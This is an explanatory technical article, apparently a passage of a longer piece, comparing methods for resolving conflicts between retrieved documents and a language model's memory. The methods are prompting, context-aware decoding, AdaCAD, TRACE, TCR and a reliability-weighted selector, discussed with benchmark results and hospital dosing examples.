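| 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.10 |

An operator who knows π can pick the better rule, so the best score stays at 0.1 up to π = 0.57 and then climbs. With more rules, the best score follows the upper edge of their lines. This edge is convex, so it can bend upward but never downward. Any single rule scores below it wherever another rule would do better.

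The argument weakens the case for fixed rules less than it may seem to. A hospital whose π stays near 0.95 can choose the best rule for 0.95 once and keep it. The proof also assumes that deployments differ only in π, so that wrong documents are equally easy to recognize everywhere. But a joke about glue is clearly easier to recognize as wrong than a one-digit misprint.

*Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests a prompt that makes a model state the answer implied by the text, state its own answer, compare the two, check the claim behind any conflict against established facts, and then decide. The prompt raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 63.0% to 78.1% with altered texts, but lowered it from 84.9% to 67.2% with unaltered texts. By these figures, the prompt improves overall accuracy only if π, the share of texts that are unaltered, is below about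 0.46. At π = 0.9, it would cut accuracy from 83% to 68%.

The gain was larger in a deliberately extreme test of 500 questions, each with a common misconception as the only context, where accuracy rose from 15.0% to 62.0%. But on the altered texts, accuracy reached 73.5% with a single instruction to use the context unless it conflicts with established facts, so the five steps account for less than a third of the gain there. Many of those texts also still contained evidence for the right answer. Gemini answered only 44.7% of the questions correctly without any text, so memory alone can't explain the 78.1% accuracy on the altered texts.

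The written comparison isn't a reliable record of how a model chose, either. When Chen and colleagues inserted a line into the reasoning saying that there was no conflict and that the model would trust the context, Gemini's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 28.0%, while the accuracy of three Claude models hardly changed.

### Context-aware decoding and AdaCAD

Some methods change the token probabilities instead of the prompt. *Context-aware decoding* runs the model with and without the text, then boosts the tokens that the text made more likely. As Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024) explain in *AdaCAD*, the new probability of a token y is proportional to

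p(y | q, c) · [p(y | q, c) / p(y | q)]^α,

where q is the question, c is the context and α sets the strength of the boost. At α = 0, nothing changes.

AdaCAD sets α separately for each token, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's distributions with and without the text. The more the text changes the model's prediction, the more strongly AdaCAD favors the text. The table uses invented probabilities and only two possible doses.

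| | "20" (the page) | "40" (memory) |
|---|---|---|
| Without the page | 5% | 95% |
| With the page | 45% | 55% |
| Context-aware decoding, α = 1 | 93% | 7% |
| AdaCAD, α = 0.12 | 53% | 47% |

Context-aware decoding and AdaCAD both turn overrides into grounded answers, but AdaCAD lowers accuracy less when the passage doesn't conflict with the model's knowledge. On passages with swapped names, where the swapped name counted as correct, Llama 3 8B scored 47.8% with ordinary decoding, 77.9% with context-aware decoding and 62.3% with AdaCAD. On trivia questions with genuine passages, it scored 85.7%, 40.2% and 82.5%, in the same order.

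AdaCAD's rule makes sense only if a large disagreement between the model and the retrieved text means that the text is right. But if a page gives a limit of 20 mg, the model's probabilities, and therefore the divergence computed from them, are the same whether a regulator lowered the limit or the number is a misprint.

By Bayes' rule, the odds that the text is right rather than the model equal the odds before seeing the evidence, multiplied by how much more common the evidence is when the text is right. If the text is right in 60% of conflicts and the model in 30%, the starting odds are 2 to 1. A dose ten times the usual size might be ten times as common when the text is wrong, which would change the odds to 1 to 5. A difference that is equally common in both cases would leave the odds at 2 to 1.

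*D2-RAG* (2026) adjusts this kind of decoding by the estimated usefulness of the retrieved text and reports gains on medical questions. The estimate lets the method favor one source over the other, but it may be very high for a false page about the right drug.

### The GRACE benchmark

The divergence could still carry some information in practice, for instance if models are surest of answers that happen to be true. Pham Van and Tran tested this with GRACE, a benchmark that keeps the question fixed and changes only the context. The contexts are sets of facts from Wikidata, not prose. Each question comes in four versions:

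- **Right:** the original facts, which contain the answer.
- **Missing:** the same facts without a link needed for the answer.
- **Wrong:** a false answer in place of the true one. In one case, Vladimir Lenin is the author of *The Double Helix*.
- **Competing:** the true and the false answer together.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones for Llama 3.1 8B on 675 questions. The plain reader is a prompt that lets the model use either source or decline. GenRead ignores the retrieved facts and works from a passage the model writes itself. TCR is Ye and colleagues' conflict-handling system.

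| Method | All | Right | Missing | Wrong | Competing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reader | 27.5 | 55.7 | 31.7 | −19.1 | 41.8 |
| Context-aware decoding | 16.3 | 60.3 | 35.6 | −45.5 | 14.7 |
| AdaCAD | 15.0 | 66.8 | 37.3 | −61.5 | 17.3 |
| TCR | 17.0 | 56.7 | 24.7 | −41.5 | 27.9 |
| GenRead | −6.2 | −6.2 | −6.2 | −6.2 | −6.2 |
| Pham Van and Tran's method | 35.0 | 57.6 | 37.6 | −4.1 | 48.9 |

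AdaCAD scored highest of all the methods when the context was right and nearly lowest when it was wrong. Llama could answer 267 of the questions correctly without any context. When these questions came with the wrong context, the plain reader answered wrongly in 19.9% of cases, context-aware decoding in 47.9% and AdaCAD in 69.7%. Each of the three was right in only 11% to 13% of cases, and the plain reader mostly refused to answer.

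Pham Van and Tran conclude that boosting the text turned refusals into wrong answers. That can't be the whole explanation, because context-aware decoding boosts the text more strongly than AdaCAD but gave fewer wrong answers. The plain reader also had a different prompt, which warns that neither source is automatically authoritative, while both decoding methods used AdaCAD's prompts. The baselines don't include ordinary decoding with those prompts, so some of the gap between 19.9% and 69.7% may come from the prompt wording.

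The measurements of α support the argument more directly. When the context was wrong, AdaCAD's α averaged 0.345 if the model's own answer was right and 0.343 if that answer was wrong. In a second model, Qwen3.5-35B, the corresponding divergence was 0.169 in both cases.

### Adding a stated reliability

Pham Van and Tran's own method asks the operator for π and works as follows:

1. **Notes.** The model sees the question and the retrieved facts, and writes down what it knows about them. It does this six times, because real knowledge should recur more often than guesses.
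2. **Confidence.** A small trained network estimates how likely each note is to be true. Software then adds a hedge such as "I believe".
3. **Two answers.** The model reads the facts and the notes, and reports the context's answer and its own separately.
4. **Selection.** A trained classifier estimates the probability that each candidate answer is right and adjusts it for π. The system gives the most probable answer if it exceeds 1/2, and otherwise refuses.

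For answers taken from the context, the adjustment is

new odds = old odds × [π / (1 − π)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)],

where π₀ is the reliability in the classifier's training data, 0.25. Suppose the classifier gives 20 mg a probability of 40%, or odds of 2 to 3. If the operator sets π to 0.9, the odds rise by a factor of 27 to 18 to 1, or about 95%. At π = 0.25 they don't change, so the system won't answer 20 mg.

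The notes contribute most. When Qwen could answer a question unaided but was given a wrong context, the plain reader was right only 8.2% of the time, compared with 67.0% when the model used its notes. Overall, the method scored 45.3 with Qwen, and the best competitor scored 29.4.

The method's advantage shrinks as more of the documents are correct. With π set to the true share of correct contexts, its lead over the best competitor was 25.8 points when a quarter of the contexts were correct and 21.3 when half were. At 90% and 99%, the lead was only 3.5 and 1.5 points, too small to be statistically significant. A hospital with a carefully maintained guideline would gain little from the method, which increased Qwen's time per question from 0.07 to 5.2 seconds.

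The method also loses its advantage when the model lacks the relevant knowledge. On questions about housing law, where Qwen's unaided answers were wrong 60% of the time, the method scored 2.0 and the plain reader scored 11.4. Setting π to 0.99 raised the method's score to 8.8. On *ClashEval*, where 89% of the documents had altered answers, Llama scored −29.1 with the method and −9.5 with GenRead, which benefited from ignoring the documents.

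When a model confidently remembers something false, the error is hard to detect. In one case, the model named John Maynard Smith as Richard Dawkins's doctoral adviser in all six runs, although the adviser was Niko Tinbergen. On *ClashEval*'s drug questions, no setting gave a low error rate. Pham Van and Tran don't claim that the method is reliable enough for medical or legal decisions.

### Can an operator know π?

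Pham Van and Tran suggest setting π to 0.25 for unverified documents, 0.5 for mostly reliable ones and at least 0.9 for a curated collection. They leave estimating π from unlabelled questions to future work. A rough guess may be enough in some settings, since Qwen's overall score on GRACE varied only between 43.4 and 45.3 as π went from 0.1 to 0.5. That is a narrow test, with a fixed mix of contexts.

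A hospital could estimate π, the share of answers stated in retrieved pages that are correct, by having a pharmacist check a random sample. If 190 of 200 are correct, π is probably between 91% and 97%. But accuracy can differ greatly between a current guideline, an old edition still in the index and a badly converted table, and π will change as staff update the documents.

The text's reliability when it conflicts with the model's memory also differs from its average reliability over all questions. Suppose the text is right 95% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to the model's. If the model's memory is right 70% of the time, the text is right in about 85% of conflicts. If the memory is also right 95% of the time, the text and the memory are each right in only about 49% of conflicts, so neither passes the 1/2 threshold.

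Sampling the conflicts themselves would therefore be more useful. The hospital could run its questions with and without the documents, collect the cases where the answers differ, and have the pharmacist decide which source was right.

### Training a model to choose

Strong models may already handle incomplete search results fairly well. *IRB* (2026) reports that when the search missed some of the needed documents, models that knew the answer tended to rely on their own knowledge. The search results were incomplete rather than false, so this doesn't show that the models would reject a misprint in a retrieved document.

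*Parameters vs. Context* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, a fine-tuning method that directly trains a model to choose between its own knowledge and the retrieved text. During training, the model proposes answers, a stronger model criticizes them and a third model decides when the debate ends. Software labels each example "internal", "external" or "both", depending on whether the model's own answer, the retrieved text or both support the correct answer. Training then makes correct answers more likely and the wrong answers from the debate less likely. After training, the model answers without a debate.

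On simple questions, TRACE raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy over the ordinary RAG prompt from 74.4% to 86.9% with right passages and from 11.3% to 37.5% with wrong ones, so it is more accurate at every π. One fixed rule can evidently be much better than another, even if it can't adapt to a new document collection.

Still, the model failed on more than 60% of the questions with wrong passages. Huang and colleagues excluded every example in which neither source supported the correct answer, so TRACE doesn't train the model to refuse when both are wrong. Some of the improvement came from finishing answers instead of cutting "Consort of the United Kingdom" off at "Consor". Removing the part of the training that prevents such truncation lowered scores by 4.1 points on average, more than the 2.8 points lost by removing the debates. With passages that were only partly relevant, TRACE often did worse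 than competing methods.

TCR, a more transparent approach, scores how well the text matches the question's topic, how factually consistent the two are, and whether the model could answer unaided. A small trained module gives the model these three scores as extra input. Ye and colleagues report that TCR cut the rate at which misleading text displaced correct knowledge by 29.3 points compared with ordinary prompting.

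TCR did much worse on GRACE, scoring below the plain reader. Pham Van and Tran had to retrain it because Ye and colleagues hadn't released a trained version, so this isn't a perfect replication. But TCR's design is also puzzling, because its formula for factual consistency compares the text with the question, and a question such as "What is the maximum daily dose?" contains no dose for the text to contradict.

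### Answers that state both sources

A system can also give both answers: "The guideline gives 20 mg a day. From general knowledge, I believe the limit is 40 mg." The nurse then knows that the two conflict and can ask a pharmacist.

On GRACE's wrong contexts, Qwen's plain reader gave a wrong answer without warning in 69.2% of cases. Pham Van and Tran's method, which can show both answers, reduced this to 11.1%. It also raised the share of outputs containing the correct answer from 3.4% to 63.6%.

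The method reported a conflict for 76.9% of wrong contexts, but also for 12.7% of right ones. As with a verifier's flags, most warnings would be false alarms if wrong contexts were rare. If 90% of the contexts were right, about 40% of the warnings would concern a wrong context, and if 99% were right, only about 6% would. Nobody has tested how readers respond to these answers.

### Documents that are right by definition

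For some questions, the model should always answer from the document rather than from its own knowledge. If a user asks what notice period a contract requires, the contract determines the answer, and the usual period in other contracts is irrelevant. The same applies when a nurse asks for the hospital's own limit for frail patients.

Pham Van and Tran accept this and recommend a π of at least 0.9 for statutes, internal policies and clinical guidance, where the document is usually newer than the model's memory. In their results, using the model's knowledge lowered Qwen's score by 16.1 points on questions about the owners and leaders of organizations when the context was right, because such facts change.

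Text retrieved from an authoritative source can still be outdated or corrupted. The search may return last year's limit, or a conversion error may turn 20 mg into 200 mg. The model's memory can help catch these mistakes. If the guideline appears to allow 200 mg but the model would have answered 40 mg from memory, the system can withhold the dose and send the page to a pharmacist. It shouldn't substitute 40 mg.
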